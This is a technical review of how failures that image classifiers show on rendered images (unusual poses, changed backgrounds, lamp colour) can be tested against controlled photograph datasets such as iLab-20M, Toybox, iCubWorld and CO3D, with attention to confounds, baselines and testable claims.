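# Checking rendered findings on viewpoint, background and lighting against controlled photographs

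## Why a failure on rendered images needs checking on photographs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "folding chair" or "tractor". To find out when classifiers go wrong, researchers often test them on rendered images, which graphics software computes from a 3D model of an object. In a rendered sweep, researchers step one factor, such as viewpoint, background or lighting, through a range of values and keep the object and everything else fixed. This is much harder with a camera. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large library of 3D models, calls random viewpoints at scale a practical impossibility in the real world. Rendered sweeps have found many failures, but they don't show whether the same classifier would fail on a photograph of the same thing.

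A classifier that correctly labels an ordinary photograph of a chair may mislabel a 3D rendering of a chair seen from below. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 classifiers on renderings of 17 objects, including three types of chair, each rotated through a full circle. The best classifier labelled a chair in an unusual pose as a plow.

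All 17 objects belong to categories in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. Classifiers are usually scored by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-ranked label is correct. Averaged over the 38 classifiers, top-1 accuracy fell by 29.5 percentage points when the objects were no longer upright. That drop measures sensitivity, which is how much a model's accuracy or output changes when one factor changes and the object stays the same.

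Abbas and Deny used pretrained models, which other developers had already trained, mostly on very large collections of photographs. Some were convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image. Others were vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. The collection also included CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that related things end up close together, and it converts text in the same way. To use it as a classifier, one writes out each candidate label $c$ as text $t_c$ and picks the label whose embedding points in the direction nearest to that of the image $x$:

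$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_c)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_c)\|}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text halves of the model. Every one of the 38 lost accuracy. Architecture made little difference; the amount of training data made more, and the best model lost only 14.5 points.

Two angles describe a camera's direction from an upright object: azimuth, measured around the object, and elevation, measured above or below its level. The front and back of a chair are 180 degrees of azimuth apart, and a view from below has negative elevation. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) uses 72 product renders per object, one every 5 degrees of azimuth, but elevation and lighting also vary, so the renders do not isolate the effect of azimuth. Abbas and Deny rotated the object against a fixed background, which is not quite the same as moving the camera. A photograph of a real chair from below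 shows the ceiling behind it, whereas a 3D chair rotated in front of a fixed picture of a room seems to hang at an odd angle in a room that is still upright.

### Two explanations, and what each predicts

One explanation for the plow is that the classifier relies on familiar views. People usually photograph chairs upright and from about standing height, so a model trained on these photographs may depend on features visible only from that angle. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) call the surplus of upright poses and good lighting in internet images "photographer's bias" in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. If this explanation is right, the classifier should fail about as often on photographs of real chairs taken from below as it does on rendered ones.

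The other explanation is that the classifier handles computer graphics badly. The surfaces may look like plastic, the lighting may be wrong, or the object may look pasted onto its background. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) raise this concern in *3DB*, which presents a software framework for testing vision models on renders, and they distinguish real model behaviour from "artifacts of the simulation itself". If this explanation is right, the classifier should label the photograph from below correctly.

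High accuracy on upright renders is not enough to show that a classifier's failures on other renders would also occur on photographs. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) checked this accuracy in *Strike (with) a Pose*. Their classifier, Inception-v3, scored 83.23% on renders of 30 objects in common views, against 77.45% on ImageNet photographs. The renders were, if anything, slightly easier, but the two figures cover different sets of categories, and the researchers had kept only the best 30 of roughly 100 3D models. Leclerc and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on renders for some objects and higher on photographs for others. With the object in an easy pose on a white background, their classifier scored 100% on a rendered lemon against 76% on ImageNet's lemons, but 17.5% on a rendered bowl against 84% on photographed bowls.

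This kind of check only accounts for accuracy lost at every angle because the images are computer-generated. Subtracting the score from below from the upright score cancels that loss. It doesn't cancel a rendering loss that grows as the view becomes more unusual, and the upright scores can't reveal one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores 90% on upright renders and 50% on renders from below, and that it also scores 90% on upright photographs of the same chairs. If it scores 55% on photographs from below, the change of view accounts for 35 of the 40 points lost on renders. If it scores 85%, the change of view accounts for only 5, and the other 35 come from something in the graphics that does harm only at the unusual angle.

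The strongest classifiers did better when Abbas and Deny rotated the background along with the object than when the background stayed upright. They were also the only classifiers that improved when plain grey replaced the natural backgrounds. Part of their loss therefore seems to come from the mismatch between a tilted object and an upright background. The upright renders contain no such mismatch, so a test on them could not have revealed it.

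The limited evidence from photographs is mixed. Alcorn and colleagues filmed four real objects (a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella) and found that Inception-v3 recognized them in ordinary poses but got some frames from strange angles wrong. This shows that the familiar-view problem exists outside graphics. They also collected 150 photographs from the internet that the classifier had misclassified and rendered a matching image for each. Where the photograph showed something unlike ImageNet, 98.3% of the matching renders failed too. That agreement is weak evidence, because the classifier had already failed on about 97% of random rendered poses for the typical object, so nearly any strange render would have failed as well. The comparison also started from photographs that fail, so it could not find the case that the rendering explanation predicts, where the classifier fails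 on a render but succeeds on the matching photograph.

Leclerc and colleagues ran the comparison in the more useful direction, from renders to photographs. For each of several objects, they took five renders that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had not, rebuilt the scenes in a studio and photographed them. The outcomes on the photograph and the render agreed 85% of the time. This is substantial, because half of the renders were chosen as failures and unrelated outcomes would therefore have agreed about 50% of the time. Agreement was weaker for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, which are likely to be harder to render accurately. The scenes used realistic poses, so the result may not extend to unusual ones, such as a chair seen from underneath.

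The effect is much smaller in ordinary video. Abbas and Deny tested their 38 classifiers on about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a set of videos in which a person moves a camera around a stationary object. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that mostly show objects in their usual views. This drop and the 29.5-point drop on rendered images measure different changes, so the gap between them can't be read as the share of the failure that graphics caused. The rendered test left out everything within 10 degrees of upright, while the walk-around videos contain plenty of normal views. The rendered figure also comes from comparing each object with itself, while the video figure comes from comparing two separate collections. Abbas and Deny suggest that the people filming did not reach all the unusual views that a renderer can.

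Both explanations can also be partly true of the same failure, so a test on photographs has to measure how much of the drop seen on rendered images remains.

### In what sense photographs are the ground truth

Ground truth normally means the correct answer used to score a program. Renders already supply it for the label, because whoever loaded the 3D model knows that it is, say, a chair. Photographs provide a reference for how the classifier responds to changes in view when light from a real surface passes through a real lens. They have no rendering gap, but they have their own biases, some of which can make a genuine failure look like a product of the graphics.

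The most common problem is that photographs cover a narrower range of conditions than renders. In *Semantic Correspondence via 2D-3D-2D Cycle* (2020), a method for a different task, matching points between images of similar objects, learned from renders but did better on real photographs than on renders. The paper attributes this to the renders covering the whole sphere of camera positions evenly, whereas real photograph collections seldom include large elevations, so the photographs lacked the hard views. Similarly, a chair dataset with no images from below would make almost any classifier look robust to views from below.

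Photographs from the web are also biased because people upload pictures they like. Objects tend to appear against particular backgrounds (a kettle is usually in a kitchen), so a classifier can use the kitchen as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the object a kettle. Testing on more web photographs will not expose this, because the same shortcut works there too. Researchers are therefore interested in controlled capture, photography in which someone deliberately sets or records a factor such as viewpoint, background or lighting. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had workers pose household objects at home, but even these poses are accurate only to within about 20 degrees.

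The choice of frames can also mislead. Singhal and colleagues show a frame from a CO3D video in which a version of CLIP misclassifies a chair seen from a poor angle. Their method generates other views of the chair and picks a more typical one, which the classifier labels "chair". This is good evidence for the familiar-view explanation, since the classifier fails on the photograph and succeeds on a synthetic image. But they deliberately sampled frames for which the model gave the correct label a low probability. The example therefore shows that the model can misclassify a photographed chair because of the view, but not how often this happens.

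Finally, some views don't show enough to identify the object. Abbas and Deny point out that a jeep seen from the bottom could be any sort of car, and that their best classifier mistook a hammerhead shark for another shark when the head was out of sight, as a person would. If a model fails on both the render and the photograph of such a view, the failure is real but isn't much of a criticism of the model. Identifying these cases requires testing people on the same images.

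### Testing a pretrained model and training a new one

Researchers can use controlled photographs to test a finished model, or they can train a model on some of the views and test it on the rest. These are quite different experiments, but the literature tends to report both as tests of robustness.

Testing a pretrained model shows what it learned from its training data, but not why it failed. Alcorn and colleagues offer two hypotheses: ImageNet may omit uncommon poses, or the networks may be fragile even near poses they were trained on. Either could produce the same wrong label for a chair seen from below. Training on a controlled set can separate the two, because the experimenter decides which views to include. When Alcorn and colleagues added strange rendered poses of their 30 objects to the training data of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, its error on random poses of those objects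 fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network could therefore learn strange poses of particular objects, but this helped little with other objects of the same classes, at least with so few 3D models in training.

Fine-tuning can make it harder to tell why a model fails on rendered images. In fine-tuning, a pretrained model is trained further on new data, usually a smaller set for a particular task. A lighter alternative, linear evaluation, freezes the model and trains only a final layer that turns its embeddings into labels. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to eleven models, using renders that showed each object in one standard pose. With linear evaluation, the models averaged 72.26% on new objects in that pose and lost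 42.03 points when the pose changed. With fine-tuning, they averaged 82.71% and lost 49.99 points. Because the training used renders, unfamiliar graphics are a less likely cause of the loss than in the plow case. But the training showed only one pose, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the loss. Testing the same models without any such training would measure something different, so the result could not confirm or refute this one.

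Tests on photographs need the same care. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) gives models labelled reference photographs from some angles and tests them on other angles in MVImgNet, another collection of walk-around videos. The models must mark out the object pixel by pixel, so a drop in performance at the new angles is evidence of how features change with the view, and only indirect evidence of whether a classifier would label the object a chair. ObjectNet's terms forbid training on its images, so it can be used only for the first kind of test.

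### The order of work

To check a rendered finding on photographs, the tester first states it precisely enough that photographs could disprove it. "This pretrained model loses at least 20 points on chairs when elevation goes from 10 degrees above to 60 degrees below, at the same azimuth" is specific enough to test, whereas "Classifiers fail on unusual views" is too vague. The tester then chooses photographs that cover the same range of views and show objects from the same categories, with the view set or recorded by design. Finally, the tester measures the drop on renders and on photographs, using the same model, list of labels and definition of the drop, and compares the two.

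The last step is to judge whether the rendered result holds, based on both the classifier's scores and the range of conditions the photographs cover. If the result disappears or reverses in photographs that cover the same range as the renders, it is an artifact of synthesis. If no photograph shows the chair from below seat level, that view remains untested, however well the classifier scored on the photographs.

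## Stating the rendered finding so that photographs can test it

Papers tend to announce a rendered finding in a form like "accuracy falls by 29.5% on unusual poses". That headline does not identify the models, the range of poses or the baseline. If $A_m(v)$ is the accuracy of model $m$ when the factor has the value $v$ and everything else stays fixed, the drop from a baseline value $v_0$ to a range $V$ of other values is

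$$D_m = A_m(v_0) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} A_m(v)$$

Working out what $v_0$ and $V$ were takes some effort for most of the rendered studies, and the finding often turns out narrower than the headline claim.

### What counts as an unusual pose

The 29.5 points come from Abbas and Deny, who rendered 27,540 images of their 17 objects. They turned each object about one axis at a time, either yaw (turning on the spot), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) or roll (tipping sideways). With three axes and three backgrounds per object, that works out at 180 images per full turn, or one every two degrees. The baseline is every pose within 10 degrees of upright, and the range is every other pose.

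That range includes many ordinary views. An object that has only yawed still stands on its base, and people walking around a parked tractor see its side and back. The average mixes these views with views of a tractor standing on its nose. A turntable can reproduce only the ordinary views, so a testable version of the claim has to give yaw, pitch and roll separately.

The stated finding also has to give the angle of rotation. All 38 networks did worst when the object had turned 90 degrees out of the image plane, which brought hidden surfaces into view. The photographs therefore need to include that angle.

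The baseline is unusually high because Abbas and Deny kept only objects that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly more than 90% of the time when they were nearly upright. This filter is sensible, since the effect of rotation can't be measured on an object that the model never recognizes. But accuracy on an unfiltered set of photographed chairs will start lower and have less room to fall. The tester can apply the same filter to the photographs, preferably using one set of upright pictures to choose the objects and another to measure the baseline. If the same pictures were used for both, lucky scores would inflate the baseline and therefore the drop.

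The condition that everything else stays fixed is the hardest to meet with a camera. In a further test on plain grey backgrounds, Abbas and Deny turned the objects about all three axes together, and accuracy fell by 6 to 16.5 points more than with one axis. When they also changed how large the object appeared, the total drop from upright was between 24.5 and 78.2 points, depending on the network. For most networks, multiplying the two separate accuracies predicted the combined one well:

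$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rotated and rescaled}) \approx P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rotated}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rescaled})$$

In a hypothetical example, a network that is right 70% of the time on rotated objects and 80% on rescaled ones would be right about 56% of the time on objects that are both. Someone who films a chair while walking around it rarely keeps the same distance throughout, so part of any drop in accuracy on the video may come from changes in the chair's apparent size.

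### Baselines that differ in more than the view

Alcorn and colleagues report a far larger effect. Inception-v3 labelled the typical object correctly in only 3.09% of random poses, against an average of 83.23% in common views. This 80-point gap can't be attributed to viewpoint alone, because the two sets of renders differ in much else. For the common views, the researchers centred the object on a white background at one of three fixed distances and turned it only by yaw. For the random poses, they used a grey background and different lighting, and randomised the object's position and distance as well as its three angles. The correct answers clustered at short distances, so some of the loss is due to small objects rather than strange angles.

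A second experiment in the same paper is closer to a rendered sweep. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed only one of the six numbers that describe a pose. For the typical object, changing the yaw angle led to an error 69% of the time, changing the pitch angle 83%, and changing either the roll angle or the distance 81%. A sideways shift led to an error only 42% of the time.

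These failure rates are a better basis for a claim about viewpoint than the 3.09%, although the starting poses were not necessarily upright. The network was right at every starting pose, so the test also counts only answers that the change made wrong, not answers that it corrected. The paper adds that a pitch change of 8.02 degrees can cause an error. That figure is the median, over poses and objects, of the smallest change that caused an error in a hundred random tries, so most 8-degree tilts may cause no error.

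The test in *Objaverse* has no upright baseline. *Objaverse* rendered about 47,000 3D objects in 1,156 categories, each from 12 random orientations on flat grey, and had seven CLIP-style models choose among roughly 1,200 labels for each render. The models were right on 21.4% to 32.9% of the renders. As a stand-in for accuracy on the ordinary view, the paper uses the share of objects that a model got right in at least one of the 12 renders, which was 43.9% to 52.3%. This best-of-12 score would be higher than the average even if orientation had no effect and the errors were random, so the difference of 17.8 to 23.3 points is not a drop in the sense defined above.

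Each object in the library has a thumbnail chosen by its uploader, which might have served as the ordinary view. But CLIP had helped pick the candidate objects based on those thumbnails, so a CLIP-style model would probably do too well on them. These models recognize randomly oriented renders poorly, but how much of that is due to the orientation is still unknown.

### Whether people can recognize the same renders

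*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) rendered 51 objects without a background and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each picture. With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.0% of the upright objects and 98.9% of the rotated ones. Five image classifiers given the same choice fell from 99.6% on the upright objects to 67.1% on the rotated ones.

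People needed time to do this well. When they saw a rotated object for only 40 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, they scored 69.8%, about the same as the classifiers. But people and classifiers made different mistakes. All the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people got it right even at 40 milliseconds.

The drop of 32.5 points is not directly comparable with the 29.5 points from the earlier test. Guessing between two names gives 50%, so a classifier at 67.1% is doing rather badly. The choice of pictures also made the drop larger. Of the 96 rotated renders, Ollikka and colleagues picked 45 because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them, and they used its wrong answer as the alternative name. The five classifiers scored 54.2% on those pictures and 80.0% on the rest. By the researchers' figure, EfficientNet fails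 on about 14.5% of random poses. If the two groups are weighted to match that rate, the classifiers score roughly 76% on rotated objects and the drop shrinks to about 23 points, which is still a large loss on pictures that people find easy.

Ollikka and colleagues also tested seven models that combine vision and language. On the rotated objects, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 96.6%, close to the human score. GPT-4o scored 84.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%, which is below chance. The researchers suggest that such models may use the two names to reconsider the picture, as people can, or that Gemini's training data may have been different. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. Still, the claim that "AI models fail on unusual poses" was already too broad in 2024, and anyone making such a claim has to name the models it covers.

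### Background and lighting next to pose

Of these studies, only the one by Ibrahim and colleagues measured viewpoint, background and lighting on the same objects. They rendered more than 7 million images of 50 objects in each of 54 categories. In 1.1 million of these images, they changed a single factor. Pose, position, size and lamp colour each varied in 101 steps, and the backgrounds were 25 photographs of sky, water, cities, homes and grass. In the remaining images, they varied two or more factors together. The training images kept every factor at its standard value, and the tests on new objects changed one factor at a time.

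| | Linear evaluation (average of 11 models) | Fine-tuning (average of 11 models) | CLIP with no training on renders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the standard values | 72.26% | 82.71% | 30.1% |
| Points lost: pose | 42.03 | 49.99 | 14.1 |
| Points lost: background | 26.17 | 22.09 | 6.5 |
| Points lost: size | 22.69 | 20.20 | 11.7 |
| Points lost: position | 5.79 | 6.36 | – |
| Points lost: lamp colour | 2.08 | 3.22 | 1.8 |

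Pose does the most harm in every column and lamp colour the least. The drops in the last column are smaller because CLIP without extra training starts at only 30.1%, so it can't lose 42 points. As a share of starting accuracy, it lost 47% to pose, against 59% for the same model with a trained final layer. Without that training, CLIP mislabelled most of these objects even in the standard setting, perhaps because of the graphics or because the 54 category names were a poor fit. A photographed test would need a much better baseline to be informative.

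All the training renders had the same standard background, so the background could not help a model guess the label. The loss of 22 to 26 points on new backgrounds therefore shows that an unfamiliar background disturbs recognition, but it does not show that models use backgrounds as a shortcut. The loss also varied widely between models. After fine-tuning, one vision transformer lost 9.83 points on a new background, while MAE, which had learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, lost 44.73.

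The rendered evidence on background is more limited for pretrained models. Abbas and Deny found that their weaker networks lost accuracy when only the background rotated and the object stayed upright. Almost no photographs show an upright object against a rotated background.

The lighting finding has the weakest evidence of the three. Ibrahim and colleagues changed only the colour of a lamp, so their result doesn't cover brightness, direction or shadows. The measured loss in accuracy is also close to the smallest change the test could register. Many of the baseline accuracies in the paper's appendix are exact multiples of 1/54, which suggests that each was calculated from 54 renders. If so, a single render would change the accuracy by 1.85 percentage points.

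Alcorn and colleagues tested bright, medium and dark settings with white light from straight above. For the typical object, the largest difference in accuracy between any two settings was 2.29 points, and they concluded that accuracy stays low in every light. That is true, but typical accuracy was only 3.09%, so poor lighting could hardly lower it. A test of lighting needs objects in poses that the model can recognize.

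### What varied training does

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on renders in which some of the objects appeared in many poses. When the share of these objects rose from 5% to 95%, a fine-tuned vision transformer's accuracy on new objects in varied poses rose from 39.75% to 73.76%, but its accuracy in the standard pose fell from 88.89% to 70.74%. The gap between the two closed completely, and about a third of that change came from the drop in standard-pose accuracy. Anyone claiming that varied training helps should therefore report both accuracies, not only the gap.

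Varying only some categories in training can also make models worse. In another experiment, half of the categories varied during training and the other half kept their standard values. Fine-tuned models then did about 50 points worse on the categories that had not varied. This happened even for lamp colour, which had caused a drop of only 3 points when nothing varied in training. A likely reason is that oddly coloured lamps appeared in training with only half of the categories, so a model could learn to rule out the other half whenever the lamp was an odd colour.

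### Scenes that no camera would record

Some rendered results concern scenes that no one could photograph, such as a fire engine hanging upside down in mid-air. Of the 17 objects that Abbas and Deny used, a person could turn over perhaps six by hand, including the folding chair, the table lamp and the shopping cart. For objects as large as the airliner or the tank, photographs can test little beyond the yaw views, unless the photographer uses toys.

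The renders of Alcorn and colleagues, *Objaverse* and Ollikka and colleagues avoid mismatched backgrounds by having none. But real objects rest on something, and the floor under a chair shows which way up it is. A classifier might do better on a photograph of an overturned chair than on the render because the floor helps, or worse because the floor is cluttered. The tester would learn little about the graphics from either result. The tester can reduce this problem by photographing objects against a plain sheet, or by restricting the claim to renders with a natural background. *Objaverse* also includes cartoon and abstract chairs that have no real counterpart to photograph.

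Ibrahim and colleagues used photographs as backgrounds but kept them fixed while changing the object's size, so an enlarged object can look gigantic against a normal street. Moving a real camera closer also enlarges the object, but it changes the perspective and how much of the scene is visible. Their size result is therefore difficult to reproduce with a camera, but testing their background result only requires moving the object to another place.

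Cutting objects out of photographs avoids computer-generated surfaces without requiring a studio. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) pasted 614 objects from 62 classes onto 867 uncluttered backgrounds and varied their size, location and rotation, which gave 611,608 images. The rotation only spins a flat picture in steps of 20 degrees and never shows the object's back or underside, so the set can't test viewpoint in the usual sense. The light on the object also may not match the light in the background.

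Cut-outs can still help test one part of the viewpoint claim, rotation in the image plane. If a classifier fails on an upside-down cut-out of a chair as often as on a render rotated by the same amount, the render's plastic look is probably not the cause. Yung and colleagues are careful about absolute scores and mainly compare models. In one comparison, a CLIP model was less affected by the object's location than a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy was more than 10 points higher.

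Even when the scene is realistic, single pictures are a poor test. Alcorn and colleagues collected 56 photographs of 17 objects for which they had exact 3D models, such as a particular make and year of car. They replaced the object in each photograph with a render of its 3D model in the same pose. Inception-v3 gave the render and the photograph the same label 71.43% of the time. Because more than a quarter of the labels differed, a few matched pairs can't show whether a rendered failure is real. The claim should therefore be about average accuracy over many objects. Leclerc and colleagues' simulator is well suited to producing such averages because it covers many of these earlier tests in one system and can change factors separately or together.

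### Four claims to test

The rendered studies date from 2018 to 2024, so the claims below are about classifiers from that period. Anyone testing a newer model has to repeat the rendered test on it before turning to photographs.

1. **Viewpoint matters a lot.** Classifiers that have had no training on renders lose 14.5 to 45.5 points, and 29.5 on average, when an object that they recognize upright turns more than 10 degrees about one axis. The loss is greatest near 90 degrees. The claim fails if the same classifiers lose only a few points on photographs that cover the same axes and angles.

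2. **Background matters.** Models that have learned objects on one background lose 22 to 26 points on average when the background changes and the object does not, which is roughly half of what they lose to pose. The claim fails if moving a photographed object to a new setting, with the view and the light unchanged, costs such models almost nothing.

3. **Lighting matters less.** The same models lose 2 to 3 points on average when the colour of a lamp changes. The claim fails if a similar change of lamp colour in photographs costs about as much as a change of background. The renders support no firm claim about brightness, direction or shadows.

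4. **Varied training helps, within limits.** Models that have seen objects in only one pose lose 42 to 50 points on average when new objects appear in other poses. Showing most of the training objects in many poses removes most of that loss for new objects in the same categories, at some cost to accuracy in the standard pose. It does not help categories that training showed in only one pose. The claim fails if models trained on photographs from many angles do no better at new angles than models trained on photographs from one, or if the benefit carries over fully to categories photographed from a single angle.

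## Choosing the photographs

No existing collection of photographs can test all four claims. The collections that change one factor at a time mostly show toys or small objects in a laboratory. In those that show real objects in real rooms, the background and the light tend to change along with the viewpoint. When two factors change together they are confounded, and nobody can tell which of them lowered the accuracy.

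There are four ways to take such photographs. A machine can set the angle and the lamps, a person can hold the object up to a camera, a person can carry the camera around the object, or people can photograph objects at home by following instructions. The tester needs to know what each method changes, keeps fixed and records.

### Turntables and robot arms

The largest collection from a rig is iLab-20M, which has about 22 million photographs of toy vehicles. Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015) describe the machine in *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* A toy stands on a round plate that turns 45 degrees at a time and so stops at eight angles. Eleven webcams look at it from a semicircular arch. Four lamps stand at the corners, and either one of them or all four are on, which makes five lighting conditions. Each webcam takes its picture at three focus settings.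 The rig goes through every combination, so the number of photographs per toy and background is

$$11 \times 8 \times 5 \times 3 = 1{,}320$$

Every angle occurs with every lamp and every camera, so a tester can select the pictures from one camera, under one lamp and at one focus setting, to test the effect of turning only the plate. This is the closest photographs can get to a rendered sweep. The researchers also switched off the webcams' automatic exposure, focus and white balance. Automatic exposure would brighten a dim scene and so undo part of the lighting change that the tester wants to measure.

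The backgrounds are less well separated from the type of toy. Borji and colleagues printed 125 satellite images, added seven plain backgrounds, and photographed each toy on an average of about 23 of these. They matched the scenery to the toy, putting boats on water and cars on roads. A model trained on these photographs could therefore use water as a shortcut for "boat", and a tester looking for a boat on a road to check for this will probably not find one. A smaller confound is that each position on the arch has its own webcam, so any fault in one webcam looks like an effect of its position.

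The images in iLab-20M are ordinary photographs, so they have no rendering gap, although Borji and colleagues call it a "synthetic dataset". They use "synthetic" for any pictures made under controlled conditions, including photographs taken on a turntable, to distinguish them from pictures gathered on the web.

The published descriptions also differ on what the collection contains. Borji and colleagues count 16 categories, but one served only for calibration. Zhao and Itti (2016), in *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information*, count 15 categories and 704 toys, whereas the earlier paper's table adds up to 718 toys without the calibration objects. That table also lists 25 train wagons on 37 backgrounds each, which should come to 1.2 million photographs, but the listed total is 462,000. It would be wise to count the files for each combination before assuming none are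 missing.

The disagreement about the angles could cause a more serious error. Borji and colleagues call the plate's rotation azimuth and the camera's position on the arch elevation. Zhao and Itti call the 11 camera positions azimuth angles, and so does *Pose Augmentation* (2020). Borji and colleagues' description fits the hardware better, since turning the plate changes which side of the toy faces a given camera. A tester who followed the later papers might report an effect of walking around an object when the photographs showed the effect of looking down on it.

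iLab-20M has a second part, in which Borji and colleagues placed several toys together on a printed landscape. One robot arm carried a lamp and another carried the camera, either to random positions or to several positions around a chosen toy. View, distance and light can all differ between two of these pictures, so they are less useful for isolating a factor.

Older turntable collections are smaller. *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2018) compares 15 collections, including Toybox itself, that show the same object many times. COIL-100 has 100 objects, each photographed from 72 angles on a black background. It has roughly one object per category, so a result for mugs would come from a single mug. NORB has ten toys in each of five categories and 3,888 pictures of each toy, which works out to 648 views under each of six lighting conditions.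 But its makers painted every toy a uniform colour and took the pictures in greyscale on blank backgrounds, so a classifier trained on colour photographs might do badly on them whatever the view.

ALOI has 1,000 objects and 72 angles, but only about 111 pictures of each object, which is too few to show every angle under even two lights. Most of the other pictures change the direction or colour of the light while the object stays still. ALOI is therefore one of the few datasets that can be used to test a change of lamp colour, which iLab-20M does not include.

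The RGB-D Object Dataset has 300 household objects in 51 categories. *Pose Augmentation* reports that each object was filmed through a full turn from three camera heights. The lighting and background do not vary, so the dataset can test azimuth on real objects but little else. Two other datasets cover more factors with fewer objects. CURE-OR has 100 objects in five orientations on five backgrounds, and DAISO-10 has a few everyday objects under controlled orientations and lighting.

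*Are These the Same Apple?* (2023) introduced CUTE, a collection with two objects per category, photographed under several lighting conditions, with the angle of rotation in the file name. It also includes five ordinary photographs of each object taken outside the controlled set-up. A tester can use these to check whether a classifier that recognizes an object in the laboratory also recognizes it elsewhere, a check that is impossible with most rigs.

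A turntable hides the underside of the object on it, so turntable collections have no views from below, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Objects held up to a camera

Wang and colleagues designed Toybox to include views of each object's underside. Members of their laboratory wore glasses with a built-in camera and turned objects in their hands in front of an off-white wall. The dataset has 12 categories with 30 objects each. Cups, mugs, spoons and balls are real household objects. The ducks, cats, horses, giraffes, cars, trucks, airplanes and helicopters are toys or scale models.

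Each object has 12 video clips. In a rotation clip, the wearer starts from a standard view (a mug is upright with its handle to the right) and turns the object through two full revolutions about one axis in about 20 seconds. In other clips, the wearer moves the object back and forth along an axis, including towards the camera, and in one clip moves it freely. The clips therefore separate rotations about different axes, as the rendered test by Abbas and Deny did. The background also stays upright while the object turns, which matches their renders better than footage from a moving camera would.

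No instrument measured the angle, so the tester has to estimate it from the time. The wearers tried to keep a constant speed. At 30 frames per second, two revolutions in 20 seconds come to 1.2 degrees per frame, but uneven turning makes the estimate less accurate than that. If someone turned a mug 10% too fast for the first ten seconds, the estimate would then be 36 degrees out. The second revolution provides a rough check, because frames ten seconds apart should show the same view.

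The main confound in Toybox is the hand, which always covers part of the object and may cover a different part at each angle. If a classifier misses an upside-down mug, it may be because the fingers are hiding the handle. The light also differs between objects, since the recordings took place at various times of day and the cameras set their exposure automatically. Comparing each object only with itself removes most of that difference. Toybox therefore suits a sweep over rotation, but can't show the effect of lighting or background.

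The other large hand-held collection, iCubWorld Transformations, does change the background. Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Are we done with object recognition?* A person stood in front of a humanoid robot, the iCub, and showed it 200 household objects in 20 categories. For each object the person made five kinds of movement, and the robot's cameras recorded each one separately:

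- rotation in the image plane, with position and distance unchanged
- rotation in depth, so that different faces of the object came into view
- movement towards the cameras and back
- movement around the robot at the same distance and in the same pose, so that the background changed
- free movement that mixed all of these

The fourth recording is close to what the background claim requires, because the same object passes in front of several parts of a real room in about the same pose. The pose varies somewhat because a person's arm is less steady than a turntable, and carrying the object across the room may also change how the light falls on it.

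The rotations are less useful because Pasquale and colleagues recorded where the object was in each frame, but not its angle, and the rotation in depth followed no set axis. The frames can show that accuracy varies as the object turns, but not the angles at which accuracy falls. The photographs are even less useful for testing lighting. Each object was photographed on two days in different light, but nobody controlled or measured the difference.

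The size of the collection is also a little misleading. Wang and colleagues list about 3,600 images per object, but five recordings on each of two days come to only about 1,800 frames. They must have counted the pictures from the robot's left and right cameras separately, though each pair shows nearly the same thing.

### Walking around the object

Walk-around videos show real objects rather than toys, without hands holding them. CO3D, a dataset of these videos, has 1.5 million images of about 19,000 objects in 50 categories, according to *Not all Views are Created Equal*. That is about 80 frames per object. People filmed objects from their own surroundings, and the frames that Abbas and Deny tested came from ten categories that also occur in ImageNet.

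In these videos the object stays still while the camera moves around it, so the background, lighting and distance can change along with the viewpoint. A chair may have a wall behind it when filmed from the front and a window behind it when filmed from the back. If the light is behind the camera at the start, it is behind the chair after half a circle. The camera's distance from the chair varies with the available floor space. If accuracy falls halfway around, the cause could be the back of the chair, the clutter behind it or the glare. Painting over everything except the chair would remove the background, but it would leave the glare and produce an unnatural picture.

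CO3D's range of viewpoints is also limited. A person walking around a chair covers azimuth well, covers elevations from perhaps knee height to the height of an outstretched arm, and almost never films from below. The chair stays upright, so CO3D can't test pitch or roll.

MVImgNet follows much the same procedure on a larger scale, with about 219,000 videos in 238 categories. Its successor, MVImgNet2.0, and CO3D's successor, uCO3D, have more categories and more videos that circle the object completely. These videos fill in the missing azimuths, but the background still changes with the viewpoint, and a full circle at chest height doesn't show the object's underside.

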